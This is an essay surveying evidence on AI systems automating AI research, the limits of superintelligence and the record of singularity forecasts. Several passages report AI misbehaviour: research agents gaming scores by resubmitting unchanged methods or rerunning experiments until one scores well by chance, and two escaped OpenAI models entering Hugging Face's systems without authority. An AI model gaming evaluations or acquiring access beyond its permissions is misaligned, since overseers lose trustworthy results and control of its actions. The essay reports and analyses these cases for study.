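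Chen and colleagues then asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the faults, giving them up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Agents did no better when they started from a researcher's idea instead of their own.

The comparison favours the agents because the researchers couldn't see how their ideas scored and revise them, and because they supplied only about four ideas per fault, against roughly 150 methods from the agents. Even if every idea had the same chance of being the best, the agents would have the best one 97% of the time on any single fault, and on all seven about four times in five. The result is therefore weak evidence that the agents had better ideas, but good evidence that they can try a great many ideas cheaply, at about $4 an hour per agent for the use of the model, while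 the researchers received $150.

OpenAI reported an even more direct case of AI building AI in July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stage of training for a smaller model, Luna, after a researcher gave it a short and rather vague instruction. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* includes a correction from an OpenAI employee, who explained that most of the recipe already existed from Sol's own training. Sol therefore didn't have to discover a training method. It adapted the recipe to Luna and ran the job, which the employee said would have taken two researchers perhaps an extra two weeks.

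Anthropic's agents came closer to doing so. In an early experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, which came close to the released model's scores on the ten faults. Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 training examples, hundreds of times fewer than published recipes for other models. Nobody measured the rest of the model's behaviour as thoroughly, so this doesn't show that Sonnet 5 could have replaced the people who trained Opus 4.8.

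### When nobody supplies the score

Much research starts with no score to measure success, and somebody has to decide what would count as an answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running on Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 worth of model use, chips for experiments and access to the open web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would any other submission. They gave the two papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

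The agents had more trouble carrying out research than coming up with ideas. They proposed directions close to those the authors had taken, and one paper's highest mark was 3 out of 4, for originality. But they tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, then presented weak negative results as important findings. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the money for model use unspent.

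The agents also made poor use of good advice. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and their own review system never recommended acceptance. The AI reviews identified many of the problems that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly added caveats to the text when they needed to run better experiments. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

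Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Blind review would remove that bias, and AI-written papers have occasionally passed it. A system called Zochi got one into a major language-processing conference in 2025, with some human help on the manuscript. But blind review is inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes.

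Choosing between research plans is a more direct test of judgement. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to pick the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Someone tossing a coin would score at least 60% about one time in 25, so even this small advantage over chance is uncertain. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

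The experts could only give opinions, since nobody knows which proposals would have worked. But models improved greatly at coding and mathematics over those months without clearly improving on this test. Anthropic's test of judgement, in which models suggested a researcher's next step, did show progress, though only at moments when the researcher had already gone wrong. Good judgement may therefore develop later than the other skills research needs, and a company that automates everything else could still have to wait for it.

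### Can a model learn from itself?

Some critics think that the loop can't work even in theory, because a model that trains on its own output gains no new information. They can cite a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Let X be some fact about the world, Y a model's training data, and Z anything that a computer produces from Y alone. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. However cleverly the model rewrites its data, its writing can't reveal more about the world than the data did.

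In practice, information also gets lost. Suppose a model mentions a rare fact in one of every thousand answers on average, and its successor learns from a thousand of those answers. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact, in which case neither the successor nor any later model in the line learns it. Researchers call this kind of decay model collapse.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, give a careful version of the objection. They argue that a model trained only to imitate its predecessor will be the same model if it imitates perfectly, and that if it doesn't, nothing makes the differences improvements. They don't conclude that self-improvement is impossible, but they think it requires something outside the model that can prove it wrong, such as an experiment, a proof checker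 or a set of tests for a program.

A surprisingly small amount of outside correction can be enough. In a simple model that Zenil and colleagues use, if a share α of each generation's training comes from outside, a share 1 − α of the original error survives. Say that the outside share is 1/2 in the first generation, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on. The error that remains is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × …

which comes to 1/10 after nine generations and keeps falling towards zero, even though the outside share is falling too. But if the outside share halves each time (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on), about 29% of the original error stays for ever.

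Laboratories already use outside signals of this kind. Models practise on problems with checkable answers, and the agents in the NanoGPT contest had to run a recipe to find out whether it worked. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes the code for each idea a language model proposes and tests it on real chips, because these ideas often look plausible but don't work.

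A loop can improve a great deal without any new facts about the world. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and became stronger than any human player by playing against itself. The rules already determined which positions were won, but nobody could have worked that out in a reasonable time. The data-processing inequality limits how much information is available, but a learner with limited time may use only a small part of it. AI systems that prove new theorems benefit in the same way, because the theorems already follow from the axioms.

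The theoretical objection rules out a model that only imitates itself, which isn't what the leading laboratories are building. The objection still matters where the outside signal is weak or easy to cheat. Epoch AI's models got a real signal from their experiments but spoiled it by repeating runs until one scored well by chance. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, including by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a better score by chance. Laboratories also don't yet have a quick test of which research is worth doing.

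### Are known ideas enough?

People also make much of their progress by combining or borrowing old ideas, so a lack of completely new methods need not stop the loop of self-improvement. Fable 5 borrowed an old idea in a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible. It cut the record from 1.98 seconds to 1.83 by starting the training with shrunken pictures, a trick long used with larger image models but new to this contest. Opus 4.8 had come up with the same trick but never tried it, because it wrongly concluded that earlier entries already used it.

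Many combinations of known techniques remain untried. A thousand techniques make about half a million pairs and 166 million sets of three. If each test took one chip-hour, a laboratory with 100,000 chips could try every pair in five hours and every set of three in about ten weeks, with little need for judgement. But some ideas show a benefit only in large models, where one test can take thousands of chips for weeks. A laboratory can run few of those tests, so they have to be chosen well. Whether recombination is enough therefore depends partly on how much researchers can learn from small experiments, which also determines whether a shortage of chips would stop the loop.

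The NanoGPT contest suggests that borrowing known techniques works very well at first. In two years, entrants cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR found that the early entries mostly borrowed and that later ones relied more on invention. It very roughly estimated that invented changes took eight times as much work as borrowed ones for each 1% of improvement. If AI could only borrow, its progress would be fast until it had used up what people had published, and would then depend on how quickly they published more.

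AI may not be limited to borrowing ideas, though. A contest that rewards any small gain gives agents little reason to risk days on a strange idea, and Prime Intellect couldn't tell whether the lack of novelty came from the contest or from the models. In a side experiment, Chen and colleagues let agents pursue only methods an AI judge rated as new. For flattery, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64, while the human ideas scored 36. An AI may judge novelty poorly, but the agents could at least move away from obvious ideas when required to.

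So far, there is stronger evidence that AI systems lack judgement than that they lack ideas. The rejected papers started from sensible ideas, and the best agents in the NanoGPT contest pulled ahead by handling experiments better. Newer models handled experiments much better than older ones, which is encouraging for believers in a singularity. It is less encouraging that they improved on a task where every experiment produced a numerical result.

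### A test over several generations

To find out whether known ideas are enough, a laboratory could cut a line of AI systems off from new human ideas and see how far it gets. The laboratory would start with one model, everything people had published by a fixed date, and a fixed stock of chips. The model would develop and train its successor, the successor would do the same, and so on for five or six generations. The laboratory would give each new model a research problem that no model in the line had practised on, and measure how much it discovered with the same chips and time as its predecessors. This would test how well the systems improve AI, as well as the models they produce.

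If each generation discovered more than the last by a steady or growing margin, El Louadi's claim would be false and recombination would be enough over that range. If the gains faded after a generation or two, he would be right about these systems. The laboratory should also run a second line in which human researchers could step in. If only that line kept improving, people would still be supplying something essential. To find out whether the AI lacked invention or judgement, the laboratory could let the researchers contribute ideas in one version and only choose among the AI's ideas in another.

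A laboratory could afford this with small models, though the result might not apply to large ones. Better versions of the existing tests would help in the meantime. Epoch AI could use dozens of unseen discoveries instead of one, and give human teams the same chips and starting method. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with more papers and newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5. They could also ask outside experts to grade the AI papers alongside papers by people given the same six days, without telling the graders which were which.

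## Would a far more intelligent machine have godlike power?

Even if the loop works and produces machines far more intelligent than people, a believer in godlike capability still has to show that such machines could do almost anything physics allows, and do it quickly. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, has disputed that claim since 2008. In *Thinkism*, a post on his blog The Technium, he imagined a smarter-than-human AI appearing on the web on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and predicted that "not much" would happen the next day.

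Kelly was replying to a scenario that believers had published. In it, the AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, takes a few more hours to work out how proteins fold, and emails orders to laboratories that make proteins. Two days later, FedEx delivers the ingredients of a tiny machine that can build more advanced ones. Part of this has since happened. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of natural proteins better than any person can, though nobody has used it to build such a machine. AlphaFold found patterns that people had missed, but it learned them from about 170,000 protein shapes that laboratories had measured over some fifty years.

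### Is intelligence one thing?

*The AI Cargo Cult* (Kelly, 2017) argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel remembers where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a calculator beats everyone at arithmetic. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus by intelligence. Kelly adds that engineers always face trade-offs, so a mind built to do everything will do each thing worse than a specialist would. He therefore expects hundreds of new kinds of mind, each better than people at some things and worse at others.

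He is right that there is no agreed scale, but a comparison doesn't always need one. A machine that was better than the best people at each of fifty kinds of work would come out ahead however anyone weighted them. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), defines superintelligence in roughly this way. To qualify, a system has to beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts on virtually every task. The experts get ten years and the technology of 2010, and the system has to finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. Trade-offs between skills needn't prevent this, because a generalist can use specialists. A person with a calculator is as good at arithmetic as the calculator, and an AI system could train a specialist copy of itself for each job.

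Kelly also wrote that he could find no evidence of AI performance doubling at regular intervals, though some evidence now exists. Williams notes that the length of the software tasks that leading systems can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. But software is only one of Kelly's many dimensions, so this doesn't refute his main point.

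He also asked why the highest possible intelligence shouldn't be ours, or only slightly above it. Cegłowski isn't a believer, but he gave the believers' answer in his Idle Words talk. He said that someone who had only seen animals might think nothing could outrun a cheetah, though a motorcycle can, and evolution had no way to produce one. He added that the smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as a person or sixty thousand times as smart, and that nobody knows how to find out.

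### Thinking is only part of the work

Even a mind better than ours in every dimension would need more than thought to make progress. Kelly uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, and that nobody can discover how cells age by reading everything already published and thinking hard about it. Simulation helps less than people hope, because a model runs faster than the thing it models only by leaving something out, and somebody has to wait for results from the real thing to learn whether the omission matters.

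However intelligent a machine is, the data it has can limit what it can work out. Suppose that 1,000 patients took a drug and 700 recovered, while 1,000 others didn't take it and 500 recovered. The drug looks helpful, but doctors may have given it to the healthier patients. If nobody knows how the doctors chose, the recovery rate could have been anywhere from 35% to 85% if all 2,000 patients had taken the drug, and anywhere from 25% to 75% if none had. The drug might have helped many people or harmed them. A superintelligent analyst with only these records couldn't narrow the ranges, but a trial that assigned the drug at random could. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) examines how missing data affects predictions and the choice of treatments.

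*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) likewise argues that computation alone is unlikely to bring near-omniscience, because gathering useful data takes physical effort. This would be a serious obstacle for a machine confined to a data centre, but less of one for a machine with robots or enough money to pay people to run its experiments.

*Think Twice* (2013), the most detailed reply to Kelly, accepts that science needs experiments but argues that a lack of thought has often held people back too. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, yet the first historic flight was in 1783. Craftsmen were making lenses at least 2,700 years ago, but nobody saw a cell through a microscope until the seventeenth century. A superintelligence might find many such opportunities in what people already know.

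Such a machine could also get more out of experiments by choosing them better, speeding them up and running many at once. Suppose that one of a thousand compounds cures a disease and that each test takes a month. Testing the compounds one at a time would take about 42 years on average. Testing them all at once, or picking the right one first, would be about 500 times faster but would still take a month.

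A far more intelligent machine would still need experiments, so it couldn't learn a drug's twenty-year effects in a week. But it could make enormous gains wherever people now test things one by one or in the wrong order. Researchers can sometimes avoid the long wait. In HIV trials, they measured the amount of virus in the blood instead of waiting for patients to fall ill. They first had to learn from earlier patients, however, that this measurement predicted who would become ill.

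### Intelligence and power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether intelligence is the right thing to study. They argue that AI's effect on the world depends on power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. People 20,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today, but they couldn't light a city or fly across an ocean. Their descendants can because they have better tools, more knowledge and larger organisations.

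In a summary that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor say that the term "intelligence" conflates capability with power. A brilliant prisoner has great capability but little power. Similarly, an AI system that could run a country's electricity grid has no power over the grid until someone connects it or it gains access on its own.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. Companies have to turn new methods into products, then people and organisations have to adopt them, and each stage can only happen so fast. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes this as a long causal chain between better AI and its effects on society. Meanwhile, they think people will stay in control, and more and more of their jobs will consist of controlling AI. They consider this the most typical outcome but say they can't be certain of it.

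The distinction between capability and power is sound, but it doesn't show that power will stay with people. A capable machine could gain power by earning money, persuading people or breaking into computers. In July 2026, OpenAI's two escaped models got into Hugging Face's systems, though nobody had given them any authority over those systems. People also hand over power willingly when it saves them work.

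Narayanan has since said he thinks people can keep control without checking every task, as long as they supervise the process at enough points. But he warns that this supervision could fail under fully autonomous self-improvement, and he suggests that regulators concentrate on that. He therefore agrees with the believers that such self-improvement would be dangerous, though he doubts that we are anywhere near it.

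### Limits that apply to any machine

Other limits would hold even for a machine that already had laboratories, money and obedient staff. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, but they say a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". Their clearest example is AIXI, a mathematical definition of the best possible learning agent. Even AIXI would start out ignorant of the world it was in and would have to explore before it could act well, and no computer can run it.

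Some problems take too long to solve exactly. One is deciding whether a formula with n true-or-false variables is true for any combination of their values. Many scheduling and design problems can be written in this form. The obvious method is to try all 2ⁿ combinations. With 300 variables, that means about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, far more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. A computer a million times as fast could use this method on only 20 more variables in the same time, because 2²⁰ is about a million.

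Many computer scientists believed that no method could avoid this kind of growth in the worst cases, an assumption called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In October 2026 one of OpenAI's models proved it wrong, as *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains. This is a reason not to treat today's conjectures about the limits of computers as permanent barriers.

The practical barrier remains, though. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm still tries every combination unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such a formula. Popular AI (2026) adds in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that the result doesn't show that P equals NP, which would mean every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

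Unless someone finds much better algorithms, a superintelligence couldn't find the perfect answer to every large problem. It could still find very good answers to most problems people care about, because this limit applies to exact solutions of the hardest cases. Chess programs beat every human player even though no computer can work through every possible game. Similarly, a route 1% longer than the shortest is good enough for a delivery company.

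Prediction has a limit of its own. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, explains that in a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors in measurement grow until they swamp the forecast. If errors double every two days, then

extra days of forecast = 2 × log₂(improvement in measurement)

A thousandfold improvement removes about ten doublings, so it adds about twenty days. The gains are small for the same reason as in the search through true-or-false combinations:

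| Improvement in measurement or computer speed | Extra days of forecast | Extra variables in the search |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 20 | 10 |
| 1 million times | 40 | 20 |
| 1 billion times | 60 | 30 |

If errors double every two days, a weather forecast that reached a year further ahead would need measurements about 10⁵⁵ times as accurate. The real requirement is even higher, because errors in small features of the atmosphere, such as single clouds, grow much faster than that.

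Chaos therefore rules out predicting next year's individual storms, and probably any political events that depend on small accidents. It doesn't rule out predicting averages, such as how much hotter July will be than January, or steering towards a goal. A sailor who can't foresee every gust can still reach the harbour by correcting her course as she goes.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) draws the much stronger conclusion that no program can reproduce human behaviour, including open-ended conversation, because the human organism is a complex system and mathematics can model such systems only partially and approximately. The premise is reasonable, but a machine doesn't need a complete model of a person to do a person's work. Engineers built aircraft without a complete model of a bird, and developers have trained systems to converse without modelling the human body.

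Physics limits how much thinking any power supply can support, because erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. But today's leading AI chips use very roughly 200,000 times that minimum, assuming one step of arithmetic erases a thousand bits. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which proves that physics allows human-level thought at that power. At the same efficiency, a one-gigawatt power station could run 50 million human-level minds, though nobody knows how to build such efficient computers.

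Even a far more intelligent machine couldn't send a signal faster than light, which takes about 0.07 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth, at least three minutes to reach Mars and more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun. These delays would prevent a machine spread across the solar system from thinking as a single fast mind. A machine in one building could still do so, because light crosses 300 metres in a millionth of a second, far less than the fifth of a second or so that a person takes to react.

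Genewein and colleagues point out that the known limits don't tell us whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the climate of 1800. Critics therefore can't use these limits to rule out such achievements, though something the limits leave open may still be impossible.

### How much of an advantage is enough?

People who worry about superintelligence usually reply that it wouldn't need to be omnipotent. The same limits apply to people, so the outcome of a conflict depends on how far ahead one side is. In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. His soldiers won with a limited advantage in steel, guns and horses, but they also needed tens of thousands of local allies and luck, as smallpox killed a large part of the population.

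Machines could have several advantages at once. Besides speed and exact copying, Genewein and colleagues list the ability to pass experience directly from one copy to another. If one of 100,000 copies learned a useful skill, the others could have it within hours, whereas a human organisation must train recruits one at a time. Even Vinge's "weak superhumanity", a human-level mind that runs much faster, would have all these advantages.

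Falling costs could provide an advantage even if AI became no more capable. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of the same AI work falls fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. They call the result "cognitive industrialization" because thinking would become a cheap commodity, as machine-made cloth did.

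Cheap AI would also be available to governments, police forces and rival companies, so it wouldn't automatically put one system in charge. A machine, or the people who control it, could overpower everyone else only by gaining a large lead and keeping it long enough to use it. As Thorstad argued, slow progress would give rivals time to catch up. If all sides improved together, each would have machines to defend itself.

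The reply shows that refuting omnipotence doesn't remove the danger. But it doesn't show that a more intelligent machine would gain control over the world. That depends on what the machine can reach and who opposes it.

### Mathematics, weather and software

AI's record so far gives some idea of where better thinking quickly produces results. Thinkism is almost true in mathematics, where answers follow from the axioms, a computer can check each step, and nobody has to wait for a cell to grow or a factory to open. Williams reports that others have independently verified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude helped to find in November 2026. Earlier that year, an AI system solved another of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions chosen in 2000 as among the hardest in mathematics, with a proof that a computer checked.

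Even there, AI is far from all-knowing. In October 2026 OpenAI posted manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematical problems, Retraction Watch reported. Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or advanced roughly one problem in eleven, which is impressive but leaves most of them unsolved.

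Finding a flaw in software can give a machine more power than discovering a theorem about prime numbers. A program's code determines what it will do, so a machine can find a flaw by reasoning and test it in seconds. Genewein and colleagues cite an AI system that recently found nearly a thousand flaws that could let a user take over a computer running Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers. Since computers run banks, hospitals and power grids, finding such flaws may be the most direct way for a machine to turn reasoning into power. The same system drafted repairs, so defenders benefit too if they install them before an attacker finds the flaws.

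Weather forecasting is an example of a firmer limit on what intelligence can do. AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) that Google DeepMind's three-day hurricane forecasts are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day ones. If errors double every two days, cutting the error by about 29% would give forecasters that extra day. An extra day can save many lives when a city has to evacuate, but it doesn't bring forecasters close to predicting where a hurricane will strike next August.

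Software companies face fewer physical limits, yet much of the extra work has not reached users. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that, according to the researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang, AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match. One possible explanation is that coding is only part of the work behind a release. If it used to take 36% of the time, making it 2.8 times as fast would raise releases by 30% with everything else unchanged, and even instant coding would raise them by only 56%. Programmers may also have written more code for each release, or code that nobody needed.

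Narayanan expects the same pattern in other jobs. He observes that many companies now have AI write nearly all of their code but release software only moderately faster, and that it is unclear how much their users have gained. He thinks AI will take over any task that people can specify, and that people will keep the hard-to-define work in between. The software example is good evidence about current AI. It is weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which by definition could also design, test and review software, though it still couldn't give people more time to use new programs.

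### Which meaning of "godlike" is defensible?

Noah Smith, introducing Naam's essay, wrote that "the AI of 2040 is going to look godlike", whether or not there is an intelligence explosion. A machine is godlike in this sense if it does things that people can neither match nor understand, just as a radio would have seemed godlike to a medieval monk. The forecast is defensible, because AI has already settled questions that defeated the best mathematicians for more than a century, and building faster computers and making exact copies of an AI are ordinary engineering. Such a machine could be extremely dangerous or extremely useful without being able to do everything.

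Kelly mocked this idea but accepted parts of it. He thought some kind of singularity was possible but very unlikely, and he expected AI to remake everything in people's lives by the end of the century. He rejected the notion of "an instant god solving major problems in a flash".

A machine that knows everything or can do anything is impossible, because it would have to break known limits of logic and physics. Nobody yet knows whether a superintelligence could eventually do almost anything physics allows, because nobody knows how to work out from those limits what it could achieve. But it could not, in general, do so quickly. It may be able to produce proofs and programs quickly, because a computer can test them at once, but not anything that has to grow, age or be built. Someone who says that a superintelligence will cure ageing in a week has to explain which experiments it could skip, and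 how it would know the results without running them.

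## The burden of proof and the record of forecasts

In a criminal trial, a defendant goes free if the prosecutor can't prove guilt, even if nobody has proved him innocent. Many critics would apply the same rule to the singularity. They say believers made the claim and have to prove it, and everyone else may ignore it until they do. Believers reply that nobody has proved the opposite either. Since nobody knows how strong the self-improvement loop is or how far it could go, the outcome of the argument depends a good deal on which position is treated as the default.

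### Extraordinary claims

Thorstad starts from the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He calls a claim extraordinary if it was unlikely before anyone looked at the evidence for it. Believers must therefore give "many excellent reasons" to expect an intelligence explosion, beyond showing that it is physically possible or that nothing we know rules it out. Until they do, he thinks everyone should give it a low probability. Williams argues similarly that crazy things rarely happen, and that believers are predicting the largest and fastest change in human history within a few years.

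The maxim follows from ordinary arithmetic. Suppose someone gives an intelligence explosion a 1% chance, which is odds of 1 to 99. She then learns something that is ten times as likely to happen if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. She should multiply her odds by ten, to 10 to 99, or about 9%. Another piece of evidence of the same strength takes her to 100 to 99, which is roughly even. People who see the same evidence but start elsewhere also finish elsewhere:

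| Starting probability | After one piece of evidence | After two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 20% | 71% | 96% |

Two impressive results can move a sceptic's estimate from one in 10,000 to 1% and a believer's from 20% to 96% without either person being stubborn or gullible, because they started from different estimates.

The multiplication works only for independent pieces of evidence. METR's assessment of Anthropic, the staff polls and the company's securities filing all concern one laboratory. Anything odd about that laboratory could distort all three, so they shouldn't count as independent results.

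The burden of proof also grows with the size of the claim. Thorstad assigns a low prior to growth that would leave people as far behind machines as mice are behind people. Godlike capability would be even more extraordinary than that, while a few years of AI research at several times the old pace would be much less so.

### Extraordinary compared with what?

People usually base a prior on how often similar things have happened, but they can disagree about what counts as similar. Electricity and the internet took decades to change daily life, so anyone who compares AI with such technologies will start with a low probability of sudden upheaval. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considers a longer span of history. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), he accepts that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence but denies that a qualitatively different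 future within a few decades is as extraordinary a claim as people think. Marginal Revolution's *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022) reproduces an email in which he writes that the simplest extrapolations of economic growth imply a singularity this century, or at least a new kind of growth.

He has a point about the long run. In the farming era, the world economy took very roughly a thousand years to double, and it now takes about 25. A well-informed person in 1700 who expected the next three centuries to resemble the previous thirty would have thought a forecast of modern growth extraordinary, but the forecast would have been right. Extrapolating an acceleration has failed too. A 1960 model wrongly predicted that the world's population would reach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026.

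A rule from the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how much the choice matters. If something has failed to happen for n years, the rule gives

chance that it happens in the next m years = m ÷ (n + m + 1)

Researchers have been trying to build intelligent machines since about 1956. With n = 70, the chance of success in the next ten years is 10 ÷ 81, or about 12%. Someone could equally well count from the origin of our species, some 300,000 years ago, since nothing has surpassed human intelligence since then. The chance is then about one in 30,000. The two pieces of evidence in the example above would raise the first estimate to 93% and the second to 0.3%.

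Counting from the origin of the species seems unfair, because for nearly all of that time nobody was trying. But counting only the years of effort can be too generous. Inventors have worked on perpetual-motion machines for at least 800 years, so Laplace's rule gives them more than a 1% chance of success in the next decade, even though physics rules out such machines. Knowledge of the mechanism should therefore count for more than any tally of years. Physics doesn't rule out machines that improve machines, so the low prior for an explosion has to rest on how rarely growth of that kind lasts.

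### Multiplying the steps

A person can doubt that a singularity will happen without predicting that it won't. But someone who says there will certainly be no singularity is making a forecast. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* (2011), the physicist Michael Nielsen argued that such certainty needs as much support as the believers' certainty does. He pointed out that people are habitually overconfident. In an experiment from 1960, people who were completely sure they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time.

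He split the singularity into three events:

- A: within a hundred years, people build computers at least as intelligent as themselves.
- B: those computers rapidly and repeatedly improve themselves until they are far more intelligent than people.
- C: this changes the world beyond recognition.

C needs B, and B needs A, so

p(C) = p(A) × p(B, given A) × p(C, given B)

Nielsen asked what range of probabilities a reasonable person could defend at each step, rather than arguing for particular numbers. He thought that anyone who put p(A) at 1% would be claiming a deep insight into human thought that nobody yet has.

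| | Lowest reasonable | Moderate, low | Moderate, high | Highest reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p(A) | 10% | 20% | 80% | 90% |
| p(B, given A) | 10% | 20% | 80% | 90% |
| p(C, given B) | 20% | 30% | 80% | 90% |
| Singularity | 0.2% | 1.2% | 51% | 73% |

Two reasonable people's estimates of the singularity's probability can differ by a factor of about 365, even if their answers to each question differ by no more than a factor of nine. Nielsen pointed out that even a reasonable person who is as doubtful as possible at every step gives the singularity one chance in 500, which he thought was "edging into the realm of a serious possibility".

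Human-level AI looks much more likely now than it did in 2011, but that doesn't resolve the disagreement. Someone who is certain that human-level AI will be built, and who uses Nielsen's moderate figures for the remaining steps, can still put the probability of a singularity anywhere from 6% to 64%.

The method can mislead because its result depends heavily on Nielsen's lower limits, which he supports mainly by saying how little anyone knows. Cegłowski's strangers in robes would be right only if aliens live nearby, are on their way, and will arrive within two years. Using the same lower limit of 10% for each step gives the strangers one chance in 1,000 of being right, which is absurdly generous. Ignorance alone doesn't justify 10%. Each step needs some evidence of its own, and there is far more for A today than for B.

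Multiplying can also make the total too low, because people forget that each step's probability should assume the earlier steps happened. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that intelligence is easy to engineer, in which case each step has a 90% chance, and a 50% chance that it is hard, in which case each has a 10% chance. Your overall estimate for any one step is 50%, and multiplying 50% by itself for three steps gives 12.5%. But if the first step happens, intelligence is probably easy to engineer, so the second becomes much more likely. The correct total is the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³, or 36.5%, nearly three times as high.

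A critic can also make almost any forecast look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps, since ten steps at 80% each multiply to only 11%. Nielsen's formula covers only one route to an unrecognisable world. MacAskill and Moorhouse described another, in which AI takes over research and speeds up technology enormously, even if its own software never improves in a runaway loop.

### Dates that came and went

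Probabilities are only as good as the people who produce them, so both sides appeal to the record. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable. The early history supports the complaint, and Popular Science collected some of the worst cases:

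| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1957 | A computer beats the world chess champion by 1967 | Happened in 1997 |
| Herbert Simon, 1965 | Machines can do any work a man can do by 1985 | Did not happen |
| Marvin Minsky, 1970 | Human-level AI in three to eight years | Did not happen |
| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and its arrival between 2005 and 2030 | Window still open |
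| Ray Kurzweil | Computers match and exceed human intelligence in 2029 | Still to come |

Simon, who later won a Nobel Prize, and Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, knew as much about the subject as anyone. Such failed forecasts show that enthusiasts tend to predict advances too early, but they are weaker evidence that those advances will never happen. A computer did beat the world chess champion, though it took forty years instead of the predicted ten.

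Vinge's forecast is still hard to judge as right or wrong. The best AI of 2026 proves theorems that no one had been able to prove, but reviewers reject the research papers it writes on its own.

The sceptics' record is shorter but has recently been worse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores a tournament held in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects concerned, and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction. On AI, both groups gave low odds to what then happened:

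| What AI achieved | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters underestimated how quickly language models would learn to reason, and that one large mistake affected all four of their answers. Multiplying their probabilities, which gives one in 32,000, therefore overstates how wrong they were. The experts did better than the superforecasters, which counts against Ball's view that closeness to the subject makes people worse at predicting it, though not all of the experts worked for AI companies.

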